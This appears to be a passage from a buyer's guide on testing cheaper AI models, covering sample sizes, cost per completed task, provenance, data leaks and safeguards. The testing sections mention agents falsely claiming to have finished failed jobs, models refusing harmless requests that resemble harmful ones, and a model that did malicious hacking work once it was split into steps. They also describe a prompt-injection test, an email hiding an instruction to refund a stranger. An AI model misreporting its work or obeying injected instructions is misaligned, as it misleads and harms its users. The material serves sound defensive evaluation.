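Few buyers can write 3,900 good tasks, so most will never know which of two close models is better. Usually they don't need to, and it is more practical to decide in advance how much worse the cheaper model could be and still be worth using. The 200 tasks already provide enough evidence for a buyer who could accept a gap of 12 points, because the interval's upper end is 11, but a buyer who could accept only 5 points needs a larger test.

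### Long jobs, hijacking and harmful requests

Cheaper models have tended to fall furthest behind on long tasks, so a buyer who wants an agent to work for hours has to test it on jobs of that length. Long jobs are expensive to run, and with 20 jobs the margin of error on a model's success rate can exceed 20 percentage points. Recording how far each attempt got gives more information than counting only complete successes.

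The buyer should also make some of the jobs go wrong, for example by having a tool return an error halfway through or by removing a file the agent needs. The buyer can then see whether the agent notices, finds another way, or claims to have finished when it hasn't. A false claim of success can do more harm than an admitted failure because nobody knows the work needs fixing.

Safety tests should give the agent the same permissions it will have in the finished product. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. In a copy of the system with no real accounts attached, the tester could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to refund a stranger, and count how often the agent does it. The tester should first confirm that the agent can issue a refund when an authorised person asks for one, because an agent that can't issue refunds would pass the test without being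 safe. The tester should also write new attacks rather than rely on public ones.

An agent that resists all 100 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would get through 100 independent attempts without a failure about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 malicious emails might succeed about 30 times. Real attackers also adapt their methods, so the failure rate could be higher still.

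Which requests a model should refuse also depends on the setting. A homework helper and a tool for security engineers should refuse different things, and the buyer knows which ones. The test should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses too much won't help ordinary users. It should also include harmful tasks broken into innocent-looking steps, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious hacking requests but never refused similar work as an agent.

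### Cost per completed task

A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails. In the 200-task example, the frontier model would cost $200 at $1.00 per attempt, or $1.48 for each of the 135 tasks it completed. The cheaper model would cost $40 at $0.20 per attempt, or $0.32 for each of the 125 it completed.

That calculation treats a failure as free, but someone usually has to finish the job. If that costs $F$ in staff time, $a$ is the cost of an attempt and $p$ is the success rate, the expected cost of getting a task done is

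$$C = a + (1-p)F$$

This gives $1.00 + 0.325F$ for the frontier model and $0.20 + 0.375F$ for the cheaper one. The two costs are equal when $F$ is $16. The cheaper model saves money if fixing a failure takes a few minutes, but not if it takes an engineer an hour. The uncertainty in the test also affects the break-even point. If the frontier model were really 11 points better, it would fall to about $7, and if the two were equally good, the cheaper model would always cost less.

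The buyer can also use both models. If the cheaper model tries all 200 tasks and the frontier model then tries the 75 failures, the total cost is $40 + $75 = $115. Together they complete 150 tasks, 15 more than the frontier model alone, for a little over half the money. This works only if the buyer can reliably detect the failures. Frontier laboratories' own small models are also worth including among the candidates, as in CAISI's cost comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini.

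### What to ask the seller, and when to test again

A buyer can get some facts only from the seller. 林 suggests asking which companies process the requests, when the service switches to another model, where it stores data and whether it trains on that data. The buyer should also ask the seller to name the base model and any known teacher models, and to provide safety results for the exact version on sale. Many developers publish no such results. If the seller can't provide them either, the buyer has to do more of the safety testing.

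All of this evidence goes out of date when the model changes. A buyer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and repeat the tests after every update. Running a small set of tasks every week can catch unannounced changes. With 50 tasks, a single score has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the buyer could notice a broken or much weaker model but not a slight decline. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint may pass their checks once and serve a different model later. Four of the 17 resellers they identified had closed by the time they published.

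### When origin matters

An open-weight model that passes every test may still have a licence that sets conditions for commercial use, and a fine-tuned model can carry conditions from more than one source. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, also come with the licences of the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. A buyer who doesn't know the base model can't check its licence.

The US government is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. American accusations of illicit distillation could also lead to sanctions against a developer, which might leave its customers without support or updates. A buyer in a regulated industry or with government contracts has more to lose from such measures than a small company that could switch models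 in a day.

For data security, the company running the model matters more than the company that trained it. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and dummy logins, then watched for anyone using them. The Standard reports that someone opened links from requests forwarded to MiniMax's cloud, even when the customer had asked that no data be kept. This didn't happen when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves.

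MiniMax said that its security system had collected the links and automatically opened some to check for threats, and that it had since stopped. That could explain many of the visits, but it is less convincing for the link that turned up weeks later in a workplace chat channel, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, dropped three of them after Dragos reported its findings. Buyers can plant links of their own, but if nobody opens them, that doesn't prove that nobody kept the data.

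Anthropic's rerouting allegation raises the same issue. Anthropic says that one engineer at a Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several companies, and that Moonshot passed these on to Claude. Anthropic also alleges that Xiaomi made training data by replaying its own users' conversations through Claude, including many that had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

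A developer's dependence on a teacher model matters to a buyer who expects the product to keep improving. Anthropic has made Claude's reasoning harder to collect, so a developer that relied on it might progress more slowly. A model the buyer has already downloaded keeps its present abilities whatever happens to the teacher.

Where a model's abilities came from matters much less for a narrow job with answers that are easy to check. For example, a company might run an open-weight model on its own servers to sort support messages into 20 categories, under a licence that allows this use, and have staff check a sample every week. If the model sorts accurately, whether it learned this from Claude or from its developer's own data makes little practical difference.

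### Using a cheaper model that passes

When a cheaper model passes, the buyer has good reason to choose it. The savings can pay for more attempts, more checking or more work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and second on cost per task. Cursor trains its models with the same tools its customers use, so these rankings are better evidence for a company that works in Cursor's editor than for one that would use the model elsewhere.

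A buyer that runs open weights also keeps its data in-house, knows which model is answering and decides when to update. But it has to do the work that a closed model's provider would otherwise do, which includes screening requests and answers for dangerous content, controlling who can use the system, and keeping logs and watching them for misuse. An agent needs narrow permissions, a test environment that is really cut off from the internet, and a person's approval before it sends money or deletes data. The buyer also needs a way to shut the system down and return to an earlier version.

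These protections cost money and will block some legitimate work, so the buyer should add them before the final round of tests and include them in the cost per task. Otherwise the buyer would be comparing an unprotected model with a closed one whose price already includes its safeguards.
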